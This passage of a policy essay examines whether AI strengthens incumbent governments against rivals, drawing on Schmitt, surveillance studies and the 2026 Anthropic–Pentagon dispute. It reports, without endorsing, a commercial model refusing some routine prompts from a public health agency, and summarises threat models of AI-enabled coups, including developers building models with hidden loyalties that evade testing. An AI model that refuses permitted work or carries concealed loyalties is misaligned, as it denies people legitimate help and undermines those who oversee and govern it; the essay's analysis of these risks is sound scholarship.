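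Replacing vague terms with precise criteria is one way to reduce the premium, but *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson 2026) gives a reason for caution when AI applies the criteria. In the paper's formal model, some government actions are clearly allowed, some are clearly forbidden, and the rest are disputed. An agency builds a review procedure that passes or flags each action, and a new government, which may have autocratic aims, inherits it. Precise criteria and good records expose blatant violations. Once they have deterred those, however, more uniform criteria can increase the danger, because a government can learn exactly where the boundary lies and revise a disputed action until it passes.

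Peterson illustrates this with an executive that wants to use a regulatory agency against its opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, the executive would have to persuade many officials to read the rules selectively, and some would refuse, leak or contradict each other. An AI system could write plausible reasons for every case. Peterson offers a mathematical model, not data from real agencies, and he does not conclude that governments should give up precise rules. But his argument suggests that a legislature should also limit how often officials may resubmit the same case and who may study the review system.

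The most powerful open-ended term is "emergency". Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies in force in the United States and notes that courts usually defer to presidents who declare them. He expects AI-assisted attacks on power grids or banks to make emergencies more frequent, and adds that the president's own AI systems may soon assess the threats. Schmitt thought the premium was hardest to calculate in abnormal times. If Rozenshtein is right, such times could become the usual condition, and the incumbent would run the system that identifies them.

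### More orders than a court can hear

The presumption of legality could grow even if officials and judges behaved as they do now. Suppose, using invented figures, that a court can hear 200 urgent cases before polling day. It can review every order if the police issue 100 against campaign events, but only 2 percent if an AI system issues 10,000. Suppose also that one order in ten is unlawful, that the court always recognises an unlawful order, and that cases reach it at random unless the table states otherwise.

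| Situation | Orders | Cases the court can hear | Unlawful orders | Unlawful orders in force on polling day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police write the orders | 100 | 200 | 10 | 0 |
| AI writes the orders | 10,000 | 200 | 1,000 | About 980 |
| AI also makes the court ten times faster | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | About 800 |
| Lawyers also use AI to pick out the unlawful orders | 10,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

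In the second row, the system makes no more mistakes per order than the police did. Yet about 980 unlawful orders stay in force because nobody has had time to review them. A faster court does not solve the problem by itself, since it spends nine tenths of its time on lawful orders. It also needs lawyers who can tell it which orders to review.

A court can also deal with many orders at once if they rest on the same rule. In May 2025 the US State Department announced a policy of denying visas to people whose work it regarded as censorship. *Judge halts visa denials tied to social media work* (2026) lists the work that consular officers had to look for, including content moderation, fact-checking and research on disinformation. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Trump cannot use immigration law to silence technology researchers*, a statement by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the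 government extended the policy in December to lawful permanent residents, who then faced possible deportation. On 14 July 2026 a federal judge suspended the policy as viewpoint discrimination. One lawsuit therefore suspended a policy that officers could have applied to any number of people, but only fourteen months after it was announced.

Such a lawsuit needs a rule that lawyers can identify. If a system weighs hundreds of facts about each person, the people it rejects may not know what they have in common. Secrecy makes this worse. Rozenshtein uses the law professor Ashley Deeks's term "double black box" for national security systems that even their designers cannot fully explain and whose use the government keeps classified. A judge who can see neither the reasons nor the evidence can do little except presume that the decision was lawful or stop the government from using the system, and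 judges are reluctant to stop it where security is at stake.

The presumption also works inside government offices. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, compared six state AI systems, from licence-plate readers in the United States to a policing platform in China. They had expected the features that help authoritarian practices to differ greatly between democracies and autocracies, but found the same features in both, in different combinations. One was that the people meant to check a system's output often did not, which made human oversight meaningless. The study relies on public information about six systems, some of them covert, so it cannot show how common this failure is. Still, an official who has to approve 400 recommendations a day will probably approve most of them without reading them.

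*The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) draws a different conclusion from the same habit. Niu discusses Schmitt's idea of the sovereign as the person who decides on the exception, but not his idea of the premium. The article compares AI systems to the court officials of imperial China, who chose which documents reached the emperor and drafted his replies. After a rebellion in the eighth century, Tang emperors used palace eunuchs to carry military orders quickly, and the eunuchs came to decide which reports an emperor saw first. A minister who signs whatever an AI system drafts may likewise hold the office while the system, or whoever designed it, governs.

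If so, AI could weaken the office-holder. This would not help the opposition much, because the organisers of a banned rally face the same order and the same presumption whether the minister thought about the order or merely signed it.

Niu also compared countries between 2016 and 2024 and found that those with more capable and more digitised governments had fewer publicly recorded AI failures, after allowing for the growth of their AI sectors. Such governments may absorb their mistakes quietly, or they may make fewer of them. Niu rightly treats the result as only a test of plausibility.

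### Enforcement with fewer officials

In March 1920, right-wing troops seized Berlin and proclaimed Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. He held the government buildings, but senior civil servants refused to work for him and a general strike stopped the city. He gave up after four days. In 1933, most officials accepted Hitler as the lawful chancellor and carried out his orders. Immediate enforceability is therefore worth little to a government whose officials will not enforce its orders, but officials are an unreliable check on a lawful incumbent.

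O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026), in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, describe what might happen if AI did this work. Officials can refuse an unlawful order, and they have reasons to do so: they have consciences, they may fear prosecution under the next president, and the law protects their jobs if they refuse. AI systems would by default have none of these reasons to hesitate, and their makers would design them to keep government secrets. O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that the systems could act too fast for a court to stop them, and that victims of an online attack might be unable to prove that the government was behind it.

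The chance of a leak depends heavily on how many people know. Suppose each official who learns of an unlawful order has a 2 percent chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If 100 officials know, the chance that none of them leaks is about 13 percent (0.98^100). If AI does most of the work and only five officials know, it is about 90 percent. The 2 percent figure is invented, and real officials influence one another, but it is hard to dispute that a leak is less likely when fewer people know.

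AI has already reduced the number of staff needed for some government work. Rozenshtein reports that 20 people using Project Maven, an American military system that analyses video with AI, can do work that once took 2,000. AI can also help a government supervise the officials who remain. In early 2025 the Trump administration emailed federal employees an offer to resign. The Department of Government Efficiency, which was in charge of cutting staff, used Meta's language model Llama 2 to sort the replies. The department later used AI to judge from employees' accounts of their week whether their work was essential. Rozenshtein worries that software able to do this could also search employees' messages for signs of dissent.

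### The fullest arguments that AI favours those in office

Rozenshtein's most original point is that AI could give the president much closer control of the executive branch. Many American conservatives hold that the constitution gives the president authority over every decision made there. Rozenshtein replies that until now it hardly mattered whether they were right, because one person cannot supervise nearly three million employees. Officials could delay an order or misread it, and usually they did not know what the president thought about organic labels or wetland permits. But an agency could train a model on the president's speeches and orders and use it to check every memo against the president's likely wishes, even on subjects the president had never considered.

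He also expects presidents to flood public debate with messages tailored to each citizen, since the American constitution does not limit how much the government may say. This advantage is not among the three parts of the premium, and it depends on national law. In Germany, the 1977 ruling against campaigning with public money would forbid much of this messaging, if someone could prove in time what the government had sent to whom.

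*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, goes further. It starts from the fact that nobody has ever seized a state alone. Anyone who tries needs soldiers, officials and engineers to help or at least stand aside, so these people can get in the way. The paper argues that AI that surpasses humans at most tasks would remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace staff with systems loyal only to them, developers could build systems with a hidden loyalty that no test detects, or a few people could have sole use of superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design.

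A coup in the paper's sense can happen without military force. An elected leader could gradually weaken the courts, the legislature and the press, and replace people who object with AI, until no election could remove that leader. Elected leaders have done much of this without AI, as Hugo Chávez did in Venezuela. Of the paths in the paper, this is the closest to Schmitt's case of a party that wins power legally and then denies its rivals the same chance. AI would matter where such leaders used to need people's cooperation, for example to have police break up a lawful demonstration or clerks strike voters from a register.

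The argument is convincing about what could happen if AI replaced soldiers and officials and a few people controlled it, but it gives less reason to expect both conditions at once. Davidson and colleagues think the danger could also come from outside government. The head of an AI company might use AI systems secretly loyal to him or her against the incumbent, which would threaten both the premium and the equal chance. They recommend sharing the most capable systems among several institutions and having governments buy from more than one supplier, so that nobody has sole control.

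### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best quantitative evidence concerns an older technology, facial recognition, in China, which has no competitive elections. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched about three million government purchase contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition firms.

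Local police bought more of this technology in the quarter after an episode of unrest. It is harder to tell whether the technology worked, because the places that bought the most also had the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which the police do not control. Extreme weather can provoke protest by causing hardship, and the weather on the day makes it easier or harder to take part. They tested whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it where the police had already bought more AI.

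Such weather had a smaller effect on unrest where the police had more AI. On a standardised scale, the effect was about 0.92 where the police had an average stock of AI and about 0.69, a quarter lower, where the stock was one standard deviation above average. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the same increase halved the effect. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by schools, hospitals or banks, so a generally modern local government is an unlikely explanation.

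The study also supports the point about officials. A year after buying the technology, police forces hired fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

The simplest version of the main estimate is only weakly significant, though its significance increases after adjusting for differences in population. Since the purchases, unlike the weather, are not random, some other difference between heavy buyers and the rest could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues warn against concluding that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

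The study's larger limitation as evidence about the premium is that China has no opposition that could lawfully replace the government. The study shows that AI can help a state prevent protest with fewer police. A party that cannot gather its supporters is clearly worse off, but the study cannot show how much this would help a government that faces rivals in an election.

### Government uses in 2025 and 2026

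Governments that face elections have also used AI on their critics. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* (2025) describes "Catch and Revoke", an American programme that became public in March 2025. Officials planned to use AI to search foreign students' social media for apparent sympathy with Hamas or other groups that the government lists as terrorist. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the review would cover tens of thousands of accounts, and that free-speech groups doubted whether AI could judge statements about such a complicated conflict. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations*, the government reportedly revoked or terminated thousands of student visas under the programme that year.

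All three parts of the premium appear in this case. The term "sympathy" is open-ended, the student has to show that the government was wrong, and a revocation can take effect before any court reviews it. But the reports do not establish how many revocations began with an AI finding, and foreign students cannot vote, so the programme is better evidence of how a government can apply a vague term to a large group than of how it can beat a rival party.

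India's case is closer to party politics. Inzamam and Kar (2026) report in *In Modi's India, somebody is always watching* that the government has responded to waves of student protest with surveillance technology and AI. Kava and Karunakaran's account of Delhi's surveillance network, *Explained*, describes how the city's police used facial recognition and smart glasses at protests, including one by the Cockroach Janata Party. India has no law specifically about facial recognition, so the police decide when a protest justifies it. A challenge reached the Delhi High Court in July 2026. By November the Supreme Court had agreed to hear from the government on a similar complaint, according to *Southampton police deploy facial recognition* (2026), an issue of Crow's Nest, a daily newsletter on surveillance.

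Some governments have set limits on these tools, but the limits often depend on the police themselves. In Hong Kong, where the police are adding facial recognition to the city's cameras, a police inspector must approve each search, according to Crow's Nest's *Hong Kong Police will add AI facial…* (2026). Such a rule may prevent private misuse by constables, but it does not protect the opposition from orders from above.

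A smaller American case shows how those in power can use the premium to defend the tools that enlarge it. Residents of many towns have asked their councils to get rid of Flock Safety's cameras, which read licence plates. Crow's Nest's *Met Police deploys live facial recognition* (2026) reported that an Orange County fusion centre, where police forces and federal agencies share intelligence, told police to monitor people who opposed Flock. Speaking against a contract at a council meeting is ordinary politics, but an official with a broad mandate to look for threats can treat it as a warning sign.

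None of these cases shows that AI has decided an election. O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that advanced AI had not yet fundamentally changed how the American executive works, and suspected bureaucratic inertia was one reason.

### The same tools for everyone else

Opposition parties can buy AI as well. A small party that could never afford a research department can now have a model compare a budget with last year's, draft amendments and answer voters' letters. How much this narrows the gap with the government depends on how AI adds to each side's capacity. Suppose a ministry has 5,000 staff and an opposition party has five. If AI gives each organisation the equivalent of 1,000 extra workers, the ministry's advantage falls from 1,000 to 1 to about 6 to 1. If AI makes every existing worker ten times as productive, the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1. If each side gets only as much AI work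 as it can pay for, the ministry's budget may preserve most of its advantage.

Journalists can search large collections of official documents in days, and people who receive a doubtful order can get help with a complaint the same evening. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest giving judges better AI before the executive gets too far ahead, and they ask whether government systems could report abuses to Congress or comply automatically with court orders. Such a system might be a more reliable check than an official who fears being fired, but the government, as the buyer, would largely determine whether it is built.

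Earlier technology did not always favour those in power. Beraja and colleagues cite several studies which found that social media helped protest movements and populist parties. AI might help them too, since anyone can use the common models. Yet easy access also makes surveillance easier. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that widely available language models can already sort texts, map social networks, recognise names and write code, which are building blocks of state surveillance systems. An opposition party can use these abilities to trace where a minister's donors got their contracts, but a police force can use them to find out who organised a protest and then go to the organisers' homes.

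Officials may also refuse to adopt AI, or abandon it later. At least ten American local governments had moved to restrict or drop Flock's cameras by November 2026. The elected head of Ulster County, New York, barred county agencies from using them, and the council of Milford, Connecticut, voted unanimously to require police to get its approval for new surveillance technology. Local politicians answer to voters who dislike being watched, and in a federal country the national government cannot always overrule them. Ten is a small number, though, and in the same weeks London announced permanent facial-recognition cameras on Oxford Street.

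*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) is sceptical for a different reason. It argues that democratic institutions have never really controlled economic power and that it is "simply delusional" to expect them to control the companies that build AI. On this view, states are losing power. That seems too sweeping, because governments can still tax, license and break up companies, but a stronger AI industry does not automatically mean a stronger incumbent.

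### When the incumbent gains more than its rivals

To enlarge the premium, AI would have to relieve a shortage that holds back the government more than the opposition. A government that wants to misuse its office is short of people willing to help, and AI can do the work instead. An opposition party is short of money, attention and judges with time to hear it. AI can make its money go further but cannot give it authority to command anyone. If both sides use AI to produce ten times as many documents, the government's will include more orders that people must obey at once, while the opposition will only have more arguments and complaints.

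The government would also need to adopt AI about as quickly as its rivals do, which so far looks doubtful in the United States. It would have to keep some advantage that rivals cannot buy. Rivals with equally good models would still lack data that only the state has, such as everyone's tax records and the police camera footage. Finally, the AI systems would have to carry out orders that officials would have refused, and whether they do depends partly on the companies that make them.

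The evidence suggests AI will help oppositions most with campaigning and governments most with enforcement. The organisers of the banned rally might write better speeches and file their lawsuit within an hour, but they could not reopen the square. So AI probably enlarges the premium unless courts and legislatures improve as fast as the executive. Nobody has measured the size of this effect, and it might be small or even negative in a country whose courts keep pace.

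The danger also depends on whether the government's lead is temporary or permanent. Suppose a government's models are a year ahead of everyone else's. If it uses them to win an argument about the budget, the advantage ends when its rivals catch up. If it uses that year to dissolve the opposition or to put the police under systems that obey only its leader, catching up no longer helps its rivals. A short lead is therefore dangerous mainly if the government can use it to end its rivals' chance of winning power. A permanent lead could distort every election without ending that chance, as long as the same party kept the lead.

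But if the lead belongs to the office, it passes to the next government, which would inherit the AI models, the data and the review systems, as in Peterson's model. In principle, parties could still alternate in power, but they would have more to fear from losing.

The scores used earlier for a governing party that has lost an election show how much this matters. Handing power to a loyal rival was worth 60, handing it to a disloyal rival 0, and closing the door 40. If institutions stop half of all attempts to close the door, the party should hand over however suspicious it is. Suppose AI replaces many of the officials who would have resisted, so that institutions stop only one attempt in five. With *q* as the probability that the rival is disloyal, handing over is worth 60 − 48*q* and closing the door 32. Handing over is then better only if *q* is below about 58 percent. On these scores,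 once institutions stop fewer than 40 percent of attempts, a sufficiently suspicious party again does better by closing the door.

This can happen even if both parties remain as loyal as before. Each only has to notice that courts and officials have become easier to bypass, and that the other party may soon be the one doing so. A government that expects to lose office some day therefore has a selfish reason to limit these AI systems while it still controls them.

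## Who decides what counts as lawful use or dangerous AI

In early 2026 the US government and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, fought over who decides whether a use of AI is acceptable. In its military contracts, Anthropic had ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". Schmitt had raised a similar issue before the Leipzig court in 1932, when he said the real question was who decides whether a party is illegal.

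### The contract and the deadline

The two sides agree on most of the events, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms were looser than the public's, allowing offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always excluded the two uses. The exclusions were only written terms, because Anthropic could not see what the military asked the model to do and had no technical means of enforcing them.

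In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military platform, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. Anthropic dropped all but two. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into all the department's AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would label the company a supply chain risk, a term for suppliers who might compromise military systems. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

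Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case against Anthropic, sent Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here."

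Amodei had a different reason for each limit. He thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, where a mistake can kill people. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

The Pentagon mainly argued that commanders cannot depend on a supplier who might object during an operation. Michael said Anthropic had offered exceptions to its limits only if officials called the company in real time. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's part in an operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) cites media reports that the operation was the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei had already told the department that Anthropic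 did not object to that use.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, makes the case more calmly than Hegseth did. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful uses of a tool that missions depend on. His objection is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to forbid other companies from dealing with Anthropic.

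### What "all lawful uses" leaves to the government

The clause excludes everything illegal, but how much this limits use depends on who decides what is illegal. In secret work, the government's own lawyers usually decide first. In 2006 the National Security Agency began collecting records of most Americans' phone calls under a statute that covered things "relevant" to an investigation. A secret court approved this reading of the statute, and the public learned of the programme in 2013. The programme would have counted as a lawful use for nine years, until a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute did not allow it.

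The clause also permits whatever the law has not yet forbidden. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the same department, told a senator in 2021 that it did not need a warrant to buy Americans' phone location data. A capable model might follow everyone in such data, whereas an analyst can follow only a few people. When the dispute began, no American statute banned autonomous weapons either. A Pentagon directive required appropriate human judgement over the use of force, but the department wrote that directive and can loosen it, which would expand the permitted uses without any new negotiation.

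Anthropic's terms were open-ended too. Reasonable people could disagree about whether searching ten million public posts for threats is mass surveillance. The Pentagon's clause would let the government decide such cases itself, while Anthropic's would let the company argue for its own reading, possibly at a bad moment. Both sides were therefore asking for some discretion, although only the government also commands the army.

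### Two courts and two definitions

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A military procurement law first passed in 2010 | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
| Whose conduct counts | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
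| Conduct | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The list includes "manipulate" |
| Bad motive | Required | Not required, by two votes to one |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the narrower definition. Michael had warned of back doors, but Anthropic showed that it cannot reach, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. She also thought it odd that officials had threatened days earlier to declare the same company essential to national security.

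Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the D.C. Circuit majority, answered that Anthropic shapes each new version through training and that the Pentagon will need new versions. He wrote that the test under the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Both accounts of the technology are correct, since a company that can't alter an installed model can still control its successor. But every AI developer has that control, so on this reading a secretary could find a risk in any of them.

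Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the statute she applied. To that extent, the case is unusually direct evidence that a legislature can reduce the premium by choosing narrower words. The same officials made the same accusation against the same company under both statutes, and only the definition that required hostility stopped them. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because neighbouring words in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", suggested to her that "manipulate" also meant something underhand. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had left a record of the threats it had in mind.

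The judges disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the statutes does not explain why. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. According to the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas relied on the timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI for years while the Pentagon kept buying from it, and the Pentagon acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term.

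This is a fair account of why the Pentagon removed Claude from its own systems, but it doesn't explain why a housing finance agency had to stop using Claude, or why a company that sells boots to the army should have had to. Those wider measures were at issue in Lin's case but not in Katsas's, so the two judges' conclusions conflict less than the headlines suggested.

The other parts of the premium helped the government while it waited for a judgment. The designation took effect at once, and the department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military supply during a war. The Pentagon had also claimed urgency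 to skip the advance notice that the 2018 law normally requires. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic had argued its case afterwards and lost. A hearing after a decision is worth less than one before it, because officials would have to publicly reverse a decision they had already announced as final.

Both rulings could still be overturned. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). After Lin's decision, Axios expected the government to appeal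 (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Even a complete victory would not restore the two limits, because courts can protect a company from punishment for refusing a term but cannot make the government accept the company's terms. Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic* notes that Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and that the Pentagon planned to finish phasing out Anthropic's products by 30 September.

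### Refusals trained into the model

A contractual limit works only if somebody notices a breach. A company can also train a model to refuse, which can stop an official at the time of the request, even where a contract would not. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. The refusals did no harm, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

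Anthropic sets out the intended behaviour in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The version it published in January 2026 contains a few absolute prohibitions, and one of them is helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate military, economic or social control. It applies only to flagrant cases. Below that level, Claude is supposed to weigh whether a use of power is legitimate, and Anthropic gives three tests:

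- *Process*: whether people gain the power by methods widely recognised as fair, or by fraud, coercion or evading constitutional limits.
- *Accountability*: whether the power remains subject to real checks, and whether others can later contest or undo it.
- *Transparency*: whether they act openly or rely on concealment.

The accountability test is close to Schmitt's idea of an equal chance to win power. A majority that banned its rivals by a correctly passed statute might satisfy a narrow reading of the process test, but nobody could later remove it from power by lawful means. Anthropic also tells Claude that laws may fail to prevent such concentrations of power, or may change to allow them, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. The tests therefore concern legitimacy as well as legality, and they also apply to Anthropic's own ambitions.

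The December 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists uses that OpenAI will never allow, including persecution, mass surveillance and eroding people's participation in civic processes. It does not give comparable tests for judging whether a claim to power is legitimate. OpenAI also instructs its models not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. A list of forbidden uses is easier to predict than a judgement about legitimacy, but it may miss a new method of entrenching power.

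The earlier example of the banned rally shows how hard these rules are to apply. If a police chief asks a model to draft one ban, citing a danger to public order, the model has little reason to refuse, because the order is public and the organisers can sue. If the police issue 300 bans and 290 of them hit the opposition, the pattern is alarming. But a model that handles each request separately cannot detect it, and it relies on the police chief's account of the danger. So training a model to refuse is likely to stop a crude request, such as a plan to cancel an election, but not a campaign of small, plausible orders.

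### An unelected judge that a government can replace

Hegseth objected that Anthropic wanted "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The objection is serious, despite the insults that surrounded it. Nobody elected Anthropic or OpenAI, and each can rewrite its rules without a vote. A rule about legitimate power may reflect the politics of the few people who drafted it. A model could also misjudge a lawful government. If ministers were trying to stop a real coup, its refusal to help with arrests or surveillance might benefit the plotters.

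Refusing to help is still a smaller power than governing. A company that declines a task cannot ban a party or arrest anyone, and the government can use its own staff or another supplier. This argument weakens as officials depend more on a few models. If no ministry could function without them, a company's rule about legitimacy would constrain the government much as a constitutional amendment does, without anyone having voted for it.

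At present the opposite problem is more pressing, because governments can get around a refusal fairly easily. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. If there are five suppliers, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of refusing an improper task, the chance that at least one agrees is about 67 percent (1 − 0.8^5). Officials are harder to get around, because a plan may need a hundred of them but only one supplier. A government can also retrain a model whose parameters are public so that it does not refuse. And Anthropic wrote its constitution for general-access models, acknowledging that some specialised models do not fully fit it.

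A government can also put pressure on the supplier. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design to prevent it from performing national-security functions" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Training a model to refuse certain tasks fits that description. On this reasoning, a developer that taught its model not to help entrench a president could be a supply chain risk for military systems, however good its motives. Henderson described the consequence for whichever company replaced Anthropic as "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

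Company rules are probably most useful for delaying a government, which must then find a compliant model or make an open threat that journalists and courts can examine. The February ultimatum became public within days, and two courts have since read the emails. Company rules cannot hold for long against a government willing to pay or threaten, unless the law protects a company's refusal or requires every supplier to refuse.

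### Licensing dangerous models

A quarrel over military contracts concerns what the government may do with AI. Licensing concerns what everyone else may have. In December 2026 three proposals before the US Congress would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, with power to evaluate the most advanced models and block dangerous ones. None is law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026):

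| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Effect on who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | The regulator must say yes first |
| Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act | No binding federal safety standards | The regulator has fewer fixed rules to apply |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies, and developers are liable for unintended harm to third parties | Officials see models early, and courts judge some harms later |

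The case for a power of this kind is strong. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a lawsuit after the model's release would come too late, and nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have copied it. If the decision were left to the developer, it would be judging its own case, because it gains from the release.

But "dangerous" is as open-ended as "public order". It could mean that a model passes a specified test of skill in designing pathogens, but also that it spreads what a minister regards as disinformation, or that its maker is unreliable. In the Anthropic dispute, the administration turned a disagreement about contract terms into a national security finding within a week. A regulator that disliked a company could also keep asking it for more documents while approving its competitors in a month.

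Such a regulator would threaten the equal chance less directly than police who ban rallies. Blocking a model does not remove a party from the ballot, and opposition parties could use another model. The threat grows if the government keeps using a model it has forbidden to the public. Its own decision would then leave its rivals, and the journalists who check its claims, with weaker tools. A legislature could reduce this risk by also restricting the government's use of any model found dangerous, with narrow exceptions for testing and defence.

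The rule for doubtful cases matters as much as the definition. Under the MONITOR Act's approach, a model stays off the market until the regulator approves it, so delay has the same effect as a refusal. If the regulator has to issue an order to block a release, delay favours the developer. A deadline can correct either rule, for instance by sending a case to a court if the regulator has not decided within 60 days. Waiting also does less harm here than in the rally example. A company that releases its model two months late loses money and perhaps its lead, but it can still sell the model. Requiring approval first is therefore easier to defend for models than for political meetings, provided that the wait ends.

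The more specific a statute's standards are, the more a court can check. If the statute lists the capabilities that count as dangerous and says how to measure them, a judge can compare the refusal with the test results. If it does not, the judge can ask little more than whether the regulator was reasonable. The FRONTIER Act avoids detailed standards that could be obsolete within a year, but it seems to leave more to the regulator's discretion. All three proposals would leave stronger state laws in force, which protects the public if the federal regulator is lax but does not help a developer whom that regulator treats unfairly.

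It is hard for any regulator in the Commerce Department to be independent, because the president can dismiss the secretary. Drug licensing faced a similar problem in December 2011, when the Food and Drug Administration was ready to let pharmacies sell an emergency contraceptive without a prescription or an age limit. The health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled the agency eleven months before a presidential election. Although the agency's scientists had done their work properly, her decision stood until after the election. In April 2013 a federal judge found that it was politically motivated and set it aside.

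Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in April 2027, they would begin in October 2028, a month before the next presidential election. That is slow if the danger is near, but the members voting on the regulator's powers would not know which party would hold them, so both parties would have a reason to write rules they could accept in opposition.

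### Who would decide

The Anthropic dispute gives a rough idea of how each possible judge behaves.

| Decider | What it may gain from its own verdict | Record in the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| The executive | Freer use of AI, and obedient suppliers | Acted within a week of the refusal |
| Courts | Little | Took about six months and divided over two statutes |
| Congress | The majority may protect its own president | Received letters that did not describe any milder measures |
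| The company | Sales, and influence over how others use power | Kept its limits and lost the customer |

Courts are the most impartial choice to decide these questions, but they can only apply existing rules. Congress had not decided whether the military may use AI for mass surveillance of Americans or let it choose human targets, so the courts had almost no rules to apply. If Congress defined and banned those uses, "all lawful uses" would exclude them, and neither Hegseth nor Amodei would draw the line alone. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks. They have that task partly because Congress left it to them.

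A legislature whose majority supports the president has little reason to take back power from the executive, so the minority needs rights of its own. In Germany, a quarter of the Bundestag's members can force a committee of inquiry or ask the Constitutional Court to review a statute. The American opposition has much weaker rights. A 1928 law lets any seven members of the House oversight committee demand information from an agency, but the courts have not settled whether those members can enforce the demand. Congress could give the minority an enforceable right to see a regulator's test results and to take a disputed decision to court. A disloyal party could abuse this right by suing over everything or leaking secrets, but it could not block or approve a model itself, because judges would still decide the disputes.

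Dividing the decision among several bodies seems better than finding one that everybody trusts, though each extra veto can delay a block that is urgently needed. To avoid such delays, a federal judge can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days unless the judge extends it. An AI regulator could similarly stop a release at once on its own judgement, and the block would lapse after a few weeks unless a court agreed to it. But government officials should need a judge's approval before using AI in ways that could hurt a rival party, such as searching the opposition's messages for threats.
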